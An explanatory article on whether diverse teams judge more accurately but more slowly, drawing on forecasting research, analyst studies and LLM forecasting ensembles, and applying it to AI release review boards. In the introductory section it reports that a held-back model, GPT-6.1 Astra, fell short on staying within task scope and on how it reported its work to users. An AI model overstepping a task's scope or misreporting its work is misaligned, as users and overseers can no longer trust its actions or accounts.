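# Does diversity make forecasting teams and AI release review boards slower?

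## What does it mean to say that a diverse team is more accurate but slower?

People often claim that a diverse team judges more accurately than a team of similar people but takes longer. People with different knowledge notice different things and make different mistakes, so a mixed group should catch errors that a uniform group would share, but its members also have more to explain to one another before they can agree. Popular accounts often cite an experiment with mock juries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Homogeneous Teams* describes racially diverse juries as more rigorous than all-white ones and says they deliberated longer. The nearest equivalent in forecasting is a study of analysts in China who forecast company earnings. In *A balancing act between accuracy and timeliness*, Han, Qiu and colleagues found that teams were worse than lone analysts at being both accurate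 and early, and that diverse teams were worse still. Other evidence is less clear, and some of it suggests the opposite.

The claim matters to anyone who must decide whether to release an AI model on schedule. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone its next training run by six weeks. He argued that six weeks is "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

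Developers use pre-release testing to examine a model's abilities, conduct and safeguards. A review board is a group, inside or outside the company, that judges the results and advises on or decides the release. Should a company appoint people of different backgrounds to that board if doing so might mean missing a release date? That depends on what "diverse", "accurate" and "slower" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

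### Two kinds of diversity

Demographic diversity means differences among members in traits such as sex, ethnicity, age or nationality. Cognitive diversity means differences in what members know, how they reason and which methods they use. Researchers classify some differences differently. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, count personality and education level as cognitive, but put a member's function and length of service in a separate job-related category. By their definitions, a security engineer and a biologist on a review board differ in a job-related way. The two also know different things, so they are cognitively diverse in the sense that matters for catching errors.

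Demographic traits are easy to see and count, but they are an imperfect sign of cognitive diversity. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (De Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) gives three conditions that must hold before the average estimate of a small, socially diverse crowd can be more accurate than that of a homogeneous one. Social identity has to predict people's judgements, the effect has to be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average answers have to fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose men estimate a quantity at 50 on average and women estimate it at 30. If the true value is 40, the average of a half-and-half crowd is exactly right. If the true value is 60, adding women to a crowd of men makes the average less accurate. If men and women give the same answers, replacing some of one with the other doesn't change the average.

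A group benefits from its differences when they lower its error correlation, the tendency of its members to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making* (2024) measured this correlation in a study of how well people spot false news headlines. In groups with equal numbers of women and men it was 0.194, roughly halfway between the figures for women alone and men alone rather than below both. The mixed groups showed no significant gain in accuracy.

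A team can also become more cognitively diverse without any demographic change. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports experiments in which some people judged intuitively and others analytically. The errors of an intuitive judge and an analytical one were less correlated than those of two judges who used the same process, and crowds that combined both processes did better than crowds that used only one. In one of the experiments, this held even though the analytical judges were individually more accurate. A company could likewise have five engineers of the same age from the same university test a model with different methods.

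### Accuracy in a forecast and in a review

A forecast is a stated probability, and its accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by doing that.

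A review board can err by releasing a model it should have held or by holding one it should have released. It can avoid the first error entirely by holding every model, and the second by releasing every model. The percentage of correct decisions can also be misleading, because if 10 models in 100 are dangerous, a board that releases all 100 is right 90 per cent of the time. A diverse board is more accurate in a useful sense only if it makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other, or at least if the errors it avoids matter more than the ones it adds.

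Wrongly holding back a model also does harm, though this gets less attention. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding "laziness" when the work gets difficult. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors on laziness but fell short on scope and on how it reported its work to the user. Holding it back therefore left users without an improvement. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether the company made the right decision, and the same is true of other held models. Releasing a dangerous model tends to cause incidents that people notice, but nobody finds out when a harmless model was held back by mistake, so a review board cannot easily track its accuracy as a forecaster can.

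### Four things that "slow" can mean

Deliberation time is the minutes or hours a group spends discussing a question before it decides. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) had mock juries deliberate on the trial of a Black defendant. Scienceline (2006) reported that all-white juries talked for 12 minutes less on average than racially mixed juries and made twice as many factual errors.

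Decision lag is how much evidence arrives, or how many periods pass, before a group acts. It is used mostly in mathematical models, which have no discussion to time. *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks* (Karamched, Stickler and colleagues, 2020) models agents who each gather private evidence until it reaches a threshold, then make a decision that the others can see. When the thresholds differ, the agents who need little evidence choose early. Even when they choose wrongly, their choice can reveal the better option to those still waiting. Diverse groups in this model decide more efficiently than uniform ones, contrary to the popular claim that diversity slows groups down. But "diverse" here means that agents need different amounts of evidence before acting, and they don't have to persuade each other.

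In studies of financial analysts, timeliness is how early a forecast appears relative to other analysts' forecasts. A team that argues for a week can still publish first if it started two weeks before its rivals, so timeliness does not measure how long a team takes. The result from Han and colleagues concerns the ability to combine timeliness with accuracy, and does not show that diverse teams of analysts spend longer in discussion.

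Release delay is the number of days by which a review moves a launch date, not the number of days the review takes. It is the figure that matters to a company with a date to meet, and it is easy to get wrong. In November 2026, Amodei announced both a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a postponement of early training of the next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* keeps the two separate, whereas *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six-week training delay to the release. Starting training six weeks late may well push back the launch, but by how much depends on what happens in between.

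A review can delay a launch by finishing late, or by finishing on time and finding a fault that takes weeks to fix. GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the second case, since OpenAI's stated reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", with no mention of reviewers needing more time. If the fault was real, those weeks of delay resulted from an accurate review, and a board that missed the fault would have looked faster.

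A longer discussion does not necessarily delay a release. Suppose a company can launch a model the day after both the board's review and some work on the model's servers are complete. A board of five similar people would approve the model after three hours of discussion on the 20th. A mixed board of five would approve it after three hours on each of the 20th, 21st and 22nd, which triples the deliberation time. If the server work ends on the 28th, the model launches on the 29th with either board, because the review is not on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines a project's end date. If the server work ends on the 20th, the similar board allows a launch on the 21st and the mixed board on the 23rd, so the longer discussion delays the release by two days.

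When the board is on the critical path, a better answer can arrive too late to use. *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence* (2023) models a group that pools its members' estimates and becomes more accurate the longer it takes. If the group is choosing a place, extra time keeps reducing the error. If it is choosing a moment to act, the error falls at first and then climbs steadily, because the right moment has passed by the time the group identifies it. The error climbs more steeply for larger groups.

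### Slower than whom?

A diverse team is more accurate or slower only relative to something else, and studies use different comparisons. According to one much-repeated statistic, diverse teams make better decisions 87 per cent of the time. It comes from the start-up Cloverpop, whose data covered 588 business decisions by 184 teams, according to its *Infographic*. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* points out that the comparison was with individuals deciding alone, a detail that retellings usually omit. Even a group of similar people has advantages over one person, and Cloverpop also reported that teams in general beat individuals 66 per cent of the time. The gap between 66 and 87 might reflect diversity, but it might equally reflect which companies put together mixed teams and for what sort of decision.

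The effects of group size can also be confused with those of diversity. *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (2026) models agents who learn from one another's choices. Groups of 15 reach 80 per cent accuracy, which is about half of the possible improvement from a lone agent to an almost infinite group, and agents in larger groups decide much sooner. This finding is about size, but in practice size and diversity often change together. If a company adds a biologist and a lawyer to a board of five engineers, the board becomes both larger and more varied. If the seven members then take longer to decide, either change could be the reason. Replacing two of the engineers instead would be a cleaner test because the board would stay the same size.

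Testing the claim requires comparing diverse groups with homogeneous groups that are otherwise alike. Sommers's jury study comes close, because it randomly assigned people to diverse or homogeneous six-member juries that all considered the same case. Wallrich and colleagues pooled 615 reports on how a team's diversity relates to its performance. This is a looser comparison because most workplaces do not assign people at random. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were each associated with slightly better performance, but the correlations were below 0.1, so each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. The measures covered general performance, creativity and productivity, so the averages cannot show whether diverse teams gave up speed for accuracy.

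### A number and a decision

Much of the best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting, which differs from review in what the group has to produce. Forecasters only have to produce a number, although that number may inform a decision. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), for example, describes a construction firm whose expectations of future business played a central part in its choice to move. Forecasters do not have to agree on the number or even meet, because their separate judgements can be aggregated, or combined by a rule such as a mean or a median.

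A review ends in a decision that someone must take responsibility for, and the same estimates can lead to different decisions depending on how the board combines them. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a model will cause serious harm at 2, 3, 5, 5 and 20 per cent, and the company will accept no more than 6 per cent. The company would hold the model back if it used the mean, which is 7 per cent, but release it if it used the median, which is 5. If each reviewer votes according to whether their own estimate is within the limit, the vote is four to one for release.

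Discussion may also affect forecasting teams and review boards differently. *The Crowd Classification Problem* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that groups that must decide by voting are most accurate when members judge independently, while groups that can use other methods may benefit from learning what their colleagues think. In a yes-or-no vote, discussion tends to enlarge the existing majority, whether or not it is right. So discussion that improves a team's forecasts could leave a review board's votes no better, or make them worse.

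The difference also affects how long the work takes. Five forecasters can submit their estimates on the same afternoon, and averaging them takes no longer if the forecasters come from five countries than if they share an office. But a board that has to approve a release will want to know what the reviewer who estimated 20 per cent has seen that the other four have not, and finding out takes time.

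## Does diversity make forecasts more accurate?

If accuracy is measured by squared error, the average of several forecasts is always at least as accurate as the individual forecasts are on average, and it is more accurate whenever they differ. A diverse team can gain more from averaging than a uniform one, but only if its members make different errors and are not much less accurate individually than the uniform team's members.

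### What averaging does to error

Suppose n forecasters give probabilities p₁ to pₙ that an event will happen. Let m be the mean of their forecasts, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each forecaster's error has two parts:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

The first part is the forecaster's distance from the group's mean, and the second is the mean's distance from the truth. Squaring both sides gives

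(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y)

Now average this over all n forecasters. The last term vanishes, because the distances above the mean cancel the distances below it. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

In words, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the forecasters minus the variance of their forecasts.

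If three team members forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that then happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.1167. The mean forecast is 0.7, and the variance around it is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0267. The squared error of the mean forecast is therefore 0.1167 − 0.0267 = 0.09. This is lower than the members' average error but higher than the best member's error of 0.01. Averaging therefore helps when a team doesn't know in advance which member's forecast to trust.

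*The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the identity holds for any set of forecasts, so it cannot show that a wider spread of opinion makes a group more accurate. The economist Scott Page's name for it, the "diversity prediction theorem", encourages that misreading. More variance may come with more individual error, and people who disagree with the rest of a team improve its average only if they move it closer to the truth. If all three forecasters had said 0.7, the variance would have been zero and the squared error of the mean would still have been 0.09. If the most doubtful forecaster had said 0.3 instead of 0.5, the variance would have more than doubled, to 0.0622, but the squared error of the mean would have risen to 0.1344.

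### What correlated errors cost

Whether new members do that often enough depends on error correlation. Suppose that over many questions each forecaster's errors average zero and have variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the error variance of the mean:

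σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the team grows, the term divided by n shrinks but the ρ term stays the same, so adding more people who make the same mistakes soon stops helping.

| Number of forecasters | Error variance at ρ = 0.6 | Error variance at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.80σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 5 | 0.68σ² | 0.36σ² |
| 25 | 0.62σ² | 0.23σ² |
| Unlimited | 0.60σ² | 0.20σ² |

A team of five has an error variance of 0.68σ² if its members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 0.36σ² if the correlation is 0.2. Two forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are as accurate as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.6.

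This comparison assumes that the members of both teams are equally good individually. If recruiting for difference means accepting weaker forecasters, the advantage shrinks. It disappears when the diverse members' own error variance is 0.68/0.36, or about 1.9, times that of the other team's members, which makes their typical error (the square root of the variance) about 37 per cent larger. That margin is quite generous, but it depends on diversity reducing the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2. If the correlation only falls to 0.5, the diverse team's error variance is 0.60σ², and the advantage disappears once its members' own error variance is 1.13 times as large.

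The formula also leaves out any bias that the whole team shares. If every member underestimates a risk by 10 percentage points, their average does too, no matter how large the team is. Only someone who doesn't share the bias, or who errs in the other direction, can reduce it.

### Does diversity beat ability?

A better-known mathematical argument for diversity concerns solving problems rather than forecasting. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled solvers who search for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver moves to better solutions until it gets stuck, and the next one carries on from there. The model assumes that no solver always reaches the best solution alone, but that whenever one gets stuck short of it, another can find an improvement. Hong and Page proved that, with enough solvers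 to choose from, a randomly chosen group outperforms a group of the best individual solvers, a result usually summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the Hong-Page theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. Suppose there are six kinds of solver. A random 50 will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always reach the best solution. The best 50 from a random 10,000 will almost certainly be copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same place. The random group wins because it contains every kind of solver, including the best. Real applicants aren't identical copies, so an employer never faces this choice. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects Thompson's mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but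 credits her discussion of randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) agrees with Thompson and presents its own theorem, "Ability trumps diversity", based on revised assumptions.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, in which ten random solvers scored 94.53 on average and the ten best scored 92.56. When Thompson repeated it, groups built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random group. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but give another reason to doubt the simulation. In nearly half of their runs, the members of the random group together had every possible move, so the group could search exhaustively. The values of the solutions were also random, which left no pattern for a skilled solver to exploit. When Reijula and Kuorikoski added a pattern, the groups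 of the best solvers generally did better. Random groups had a slight advantage only when the groups were large and the problems complex.

Even a sound version of the theorem would have little bearing on forecasting. Hong and Page's solvers can tell at once whether a new solution is better than the old one, but forecasters can't check whether 0.7 is a better estimate than 0.5 until the outcome is known. A team may well reject the right answer when a member suggests it.

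### Teams in forecasting tournaments

The largest body of evidence on forecasting teams comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US government. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 982 of its forecasters. The project randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to teams of 12 to 15, whose members could discuss the questions online. A typical question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

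In Horowitz and colleagues' data, ordinary teams were on average only slightly more accurate than people working alone, although the paper concludes that teams "far outperformed" individuals. The large advantage belonged to "top teams", which the project formed from the most accurate 2 per cent of the previous year's forecasters. To test whether being on such a team improved accuracy, the researchers compared forecasters who had just qualified for an invitation with others who had just missed out. The two groups were almost equally skilled, but being invited raised accuracy in the following year by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

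Each team member gave a separate forecast, and the team's score was the average of the members' scores, not the score of their average forecast. The score therefore didn't subtract the variance term in the identity, and none of this improvement came from averaging forecasts. Any gain came from working together, which improved individual members' forecasts.

Comments were also spread more evenly among members of the top teams. Their most prolific commenter posted about four times as often as the average member. On other teams, for around half of the questions, one person posted at least eight times as often as the average. Accuracy rose with the share of members who commented, but levelled off at about 40 per cent once the researchers allowed for the type of team. Within top teams, forecasts tended to be more accurate when the written explanation combined references to teammates with the forecaster's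 own analysis. These are correlations, and keen, able teams may comment more and forecast better without one causing the other.

Horowitz and colleagues did not test whether more diverse teams did better, and their pool was fairly uniform anyway. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree and 83 per cent were men, so a randomly chosen team of 13 would have had about two women. The findings bear on diversity indirectly, because if one person does most of the talking, a member who knows something different has little chance to improve anyone else's forecast.

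Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021), in *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, varied diversity deliberately. They surveyed 193 people on 29 traits, including age, education, politics, recent travel and score on a test of reflective thinking, so their measure mixes demographic and cognitive diversity. They randomly assigned the half of the sample nearest the middle of the distribution to work with either the quarter most like them or the quarter least like them. They also varied group size, using groups of about 5 or about 25 people. Everyone answered eight yes-or-no questions about world events three times: before doing any research, after searching online, and after discussing the question in a group chat.

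Diversity had opposite effects in large and small groups. In groups of about 25, the fitted Brier score of members' final forecasts was 0.119 with dissimilar colleagues and 0.173 with similar ones. In groups of about 5 it was 0.223 with dissimilar colleagues and 0.141 with similar ones, so diversity made those forecasts worse. (The study adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which makes its scores twice as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1.)

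One explanation is that a large mixed group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer. Pescetelli and colleagues imagine asking scientists whether *Variola major* will become more deadly than the coronavirus. A virologist would recognise it as the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates. A group of five scientists from different disciplines probably wouldn't include a virologist, but a group of 25 might. This would explain why diversity helped only the large groups but, as the researchers acknowledge, not why the small ones got worse.

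The result is also fragile. The analysis was exploratory rather than planned in advance, and it included only one large diverse group and one large group of similar people. One well-informed or domineering member could account for much of the difference between them. There were six small groups of similar people and four small diverse ones.

Pescetelli and colleagues had planned to test pooled forecasts, which they produced by taking each group's median and, where there were several small groups, combining the medians. The pattern was much the same in these forecasts. In final forecasts, diversity improved the fitted score from 0.160 to 0.091 for the large groups and worsened it from 0.070 to 0.101 for the small ones. Neither the benefit of diversity nor its dependence on group size was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The best of the four scores, 0.070,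 came from several small groups of similar people who could not talk to other groups. Keeping groups apart also lowers error correlation, because one group's mistake cannot spread to the rest.

The experiment also suggests that people's traits made their forecasts differ by leading them to find or believe different things when they searched online. Before anyone searched, the similarity of two people's traits had no reliable relationship with the correlation between their forecasts. Afterwards, people who were less alike made less correlated forecasts (r = −0.39). The researchers had not registered this hypothesis in advance, and they urge caution about the result.

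Simply showing people a wider range of views may not improve their forecasts. In an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Chen (2023) analysed predictions by 518 members of the public about matters such as carbon dioxide levels and poverty in the United States. After making their own forecasts, participants saw either a similar or a diverse set of forecasts and reasons. They believed these came from five teammates, but Chen had adapted them from experts' answers. Participants could then revise their forecasts. Whether the views they saw were similar or diverse had no significant effect on the accuracy of their one-year forecasts about the climate, the economy or war. Those who saw similar views changed their forecasts more often.

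Chen measured how reading a range of views affects one person's forecast. Even if nobody changes their mind after reading other people's forecasts, an average of varied forecasts could still be more accurate than an average of similar ones.

### Different backgrounds and different methods

The effect of averaging is easier to isolate in crowds whose members never talk to each other. De Oliveira and Nisbett describe three demanding conditions that must hold for demographic diversity to improve an average, and report that real judgements rarely met them in seven survey studies. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), participants completed nine judgement tasks, including predicting the points in a football game and the votes for presidential candidates. The researchers then averaged the answers of randomly chosen crowds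 of eight. Diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate than homogeneous ones, but typically by a small margin. People from different social groups often gave similar ranges of answers.

Judgements from related people seem to be less useful when combined. *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* reports two studies of twins in which a total of 602 participants made numerical judgements. Pairs of unrelated people were more accurate than pairs of twins. Twins usually share a home and a school as well as genes, so the comparison can't easily separate the effects of heredity from those of upbringing. Twins are also unusually similar, so the result may not apply to most teams at work.

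Varying the method of judgement produced larger gains. The forecasting experiment in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, by Steffen Keck and Wenjie Tang, involved 98 people and the 48 group-stage matches of the 2018 football World Cup. Participants gave a probability for each side winning and for a draw. Keck and Tang told some of them to rely on intuition, with 10 seconds a match, and others to think carefully and ignore gut feelings, with no time limit. A control group had no time limit and no instructions on method.

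The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.83 for two intuitive forecasters, 0.79 for two analytical forecasters, and 0.41 for one of each. Keck and Tang then built crowds by drawing people at random and averaging their forecasts. Crowds of 31 had a Brier score of 0.69 if they mixed the two methods and 0.75 if they used only one. Even mixed pairs, at 0.73, did better than 31 people using the same method. The correlation formula predicts this kind of result, because when errors are highly correlated, adding a second method improves accuracy more than adding many people.

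Even the mixed crowd scored slightly worse than a person would have by giving each of the three possible outcomes a one-third chance. That person would have scored 0.67 on every match under the study's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. Keck and Tang also calculated the correlations from each forecaster's distance from bookmakers' odds, because one match result isn't enough to determine the true probability of a win. Mixed crowds of 31 were also closer to those odds, differing from them by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 14.3 for intuitive crowds and 15.9 for analytical ones.

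Adding people improves accuracy more when their errors are less correlated. In another of Keck and Tang's experiments, participants estimated the dates of historical events, and the correlation between errors was only 0.07 for two intuitive judges and 0.18 for two analytical ones. A mixed pair was off by 141 years on average, while 48 people using a single method were off by 82 or 88, depending on the method. Mixing still helped at the same group size, as a crowd of 48 that combined both methods was off by only 52 years.

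In the experiment where analytical judges were individually more accurate, people estimated strangers' weights from photographs. Analytical judges were wrong by 32 pounds on average and intuitive judges by 39. Crowds of 30 were wrong by 27 pounds if everyone was analytical, by 33 if everyone was intuitive, and by only 20 if half used each method. If both kinds of crowd had erred in the same direction on every photograph, the mixed crowd would have been wrong by about 30 pounds, midway between the two. It did better because intuitive and analytical judges sometimes erred in opposite directions, so averaging cancelled part of their errors.

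Keck and Tang caution that this won't work everywhere. On a task that requires formal logic, for instance, intuitive answers might be so poor that including them makes the average worse, even if their errors are independent.

### Teams of language models

Researchers can easily compare mixed and identical teams of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, because they can run the same model several times. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each mixed team consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini Pro 2.5. Each identical team consisted of three copies of one of these models. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then forecast again. The team's forecast was the median of the three models'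 forecasts.

Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.69. When every model had the same background information, the exchange improved the mixed teams' log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4 per cent (p = 0.017). When each model had different information, the improvement was similar, from 0.475 to 0.453, but more variable and not statistically significant. Identical teams got slightly worse in both conditions, by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

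These results suggest that models benefit from reading one another's reasoning only if they are different models. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without adjusting for multiple comparisons. A standard adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125, and their one significant result doesn't meet that threshold. They also compared each kind of team with its own earlier forecasts, rather than comparing mixed teams with teams of identical models. Mixed teams had lower log loss even before the exchange, at 0.501 against 0.525 with shared information, but they don't report whether that difference is statistically significant.

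Giving the models some or all of the additional background information in the experiment also did not significantly improve their first forecasts. Schneider and Schramm had expected mixed teams to benefit from pooling what each model knew, but the models had little to pool if the extra facts weren't useful. The experiment therefore cannot show how much an exchange would help when each member holds useful evidence that the others lack.

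*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) examined which models to combine when a forecaster can use only five forecasts per question. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model with extra training in forecasting. The models produced their forecasts separately, and the researchers averaged them. On 113 questions from the same Metaculus tournament, they tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models with no more than three from any one.

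The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. Aitchison and colleagues then measured how much the score fell when they removed one model and chose the best combination of the rest. On their scale, a constant 50 per cent forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

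Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but it was hard to replace because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models. The five models' individual scores were also close enough that including a model with different forecasts sacrificed little individual accuracy. In the correlation formula, ρ fell while σ² hardly changed.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best of 101 teams and scored it on the same questions they used to pick it, which tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. They give no confidence intervals, and they treat the ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than the number of points. A developer who wanted to use the result would need to choose a team using one set of questions and test it on another, ideally with newer models, since two companies' models may become more or less alike with each release.

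## Do diverse forecasting teams take longer?

There is little good evidence that diverse forecasting teams take longer. Han and colleagues' finding about financial analysts in China comes closest. A study of diversity in American brokerage offices suggests the opposite. Most other researchers in this field have compared teams with lone analysts, without looking at who was on the teams.

Brokerage analysts, who forecast the earnings per share of listed companies, are the best forecasters to study. Each forecast is dated and lists at least one analyst's name, and the company later publishes the actual figure. Several analysts usually cover the same company, so researchers can compare people working on the same problem at the same time. Analysts also have a reason to hurry, because share prices respond more to those who publish first.

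### How researchers score accuracy and timeliness

Luo and Zeng (2014), in *Do Groups Outperform Individuals?*, use measures that are typical of this research. An analyst's accuracy score for a company in a given year is

(largest error − analyst's error) / (largest error − smallest error)

An error is the size of the gap between forecast and actual earnings. The score compares each analyst's error with the largest and smallest errors among all analysts covering the company that year. If three analysts miss by 5, 10 and 25 cents, they score 1, 0.75 and 0. Because the score is relative, analysts don't lose marks for covering a company whose earnings are hard to predict.

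Timeliness starts from a ratio:

days since the previous forecast / days until the next forecast

Luo and Zeng divide the number of days since the previous forecast for the same company by the number of days until the next one. The reasoning is that an analyst with fresh information publishes after a quiet spell, and rivals hurry to follow. An analyst who publishes 12 days after the previous forecast and 2 days before the next one has a ratio of 6. A rival who publishes that next forecast, 12 days before anyone else does, has a ratio of 0.17. Luo and Zeng then rescale the ratio to run from 0 to 1. Some researchers use a leader-follower ratio, which is calculated in the same way from the two forecasts before and the two after.

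The simple ratio can make a slow analyst look like a leader. Suppose a company announces important news on the 1st of the month, and four analysts publish new forecasts on the 2nd, 3rd, 22nd and 23rd. The analyst who publishes on the 22nd has a ratio of 19, while the one who publishes on the 3rd has a ratio of about 0.05. Such cases may be unusual, but they show that this measure of timeliness depends on when rivals publish as well as on how fast an analyst works.

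### Are teams later than individuals?

Luo and Zeng wanted to check an American finding, based on forecasts from 1993 to 2005, that teams were less accurate than individuals but timelier, the reverse of what people usually say about teams. The teams were also less accurate than their own members were when forecasting alone. The American researchers attributed the timeliness to teams dividing up the research and so finishing it sooner. Luo and Zeng note that a team may instead perform only as well as its least capable member, in which case an extra person saves no time.

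Luo and Zeng found a different result in Chinese forecasts for 2005 to 2012. After adjusting for factors such as industry experience and brokerage size, they found that groups scored 0.008 higher than individuals on accuracy (p = 0.011) and 0.002 higher on timeliness (p = 0.503). The accuracy gain is less than a hundredth of the distance between the best and worst analysts covering a company. The timeliness gain could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough that even a disadvantage as small as 0.01 is unlikely.

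Some analysts in the Chinese data published both alone and in groups. Their group forecasts were 0.010 more accurate than their solo ones and no less timely. Their solo forecasts were 0.017 less timely than those of analysts who never joined a group. Perhaps analysts who are slow on their own are more likely to team up, or group work leaves them less time for their solo forecasts.

Before any adjustment, the Chinese groups were timelier than individuals. They also tended to publish further ahead of the company's earnings announcement, and Luo and Zeng adjust for this too. The adjustment makes sense for comparing accuracy, because earlier forecasts are harder to get right, but in a comparison of timeliness it may remove part of the head start being measured.

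In *Team versus individual*, Shen (2022) used 12,249 forecasts from the first three quarters of 2020 to study how teams coped when COVID-19 lockdowns in the United States forced colleagues to work from home. Teams and individuals both became less likely to publish a timely forecast after the stay-at-home orders, but the drop was about 4 percentage points smaller for teams, and teams lost no accuracy relative to individuals. Timeliness also rose with team size, which would be surprising if the need to coordinate were the main cause of delay.

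Teams probably gained only a little time. Shen counted the days between each forecast and the company's earnings announcement, and found that teams and individuals were about equally early. Teams also updated their forecasts less often than individuals after the orders, and wrote longer reports.

Shen identified teams using a method from an earlier American study of more than 50,000 research reports. In that study, teams' forecasts were about 6 per cent more accurate than individuals' and less out of date.

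Teams were more accurate than individuals in some of these studies and less accurate in others, but they weren't clearly later in any of them. However, these comparisons test the effect of teamwork, not diversity. They don't distinguish a team of two analysts with the same training and background from a team of two with nothing in common.

### Are diverse teams later than uniform ones?

Han and colleagues found that teams balance accuracy and timeliness worse than individuals, and that diverse teams do so worst of all. This is the strongest support for the trade-off in forecasting, but a worse balance doesn't necessarily mean a later forecast. A diverse team could balance the two worse than a uniform team by publishing a less accurate forecast on the same day, or an equally accurate one later. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size or the formula for the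 balance, and it reports no separate result for lateness.

Luo and Zeng also used Chinese data, yet their groups were more accurate than individuals and just as timely. Both findings can be true. For example, a lone analyst might score 0.6 for accuracy on both early and late forecasts, while a team scores 0.4 on early forecasts and 0.9 on late ones. If each publishes half of its forecasts early, they are equally timely on average, and the team has the higher average accuracy, at 0.65. But publishing early lowers only the team's accuracy, by 0.5. This example doesn't show that real teams behave this way, and the studies may differ because of their years or methods.

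Han and colleagues also found that teams did significantly better if they included a star analyst, if members came from the province where the company had its headquarters, or if members had graduated from the same college. A star brings ability, and someone from the company's home province may bring local knowledge, so a brokerage could add either to a team without making its members more alike. Only the college result suggests that similarity itself helps, perhaps because people who trained together need to explain less to each other. But former classmates may also benefit from sharing useful contacts.

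Confucianism worsened the balance between diversity's benefits and costs. *Brokerage office diversity and analysts’ forecast performance*, an undated draft, describes Confucian cultures as strongly emphasizing social harmony. Team members might therefore be reluctant to challenge a colleague openly, which would make their differences less useful. If that is the reason, diverse teams might do better where junior analysts argue more freely with senior ones.

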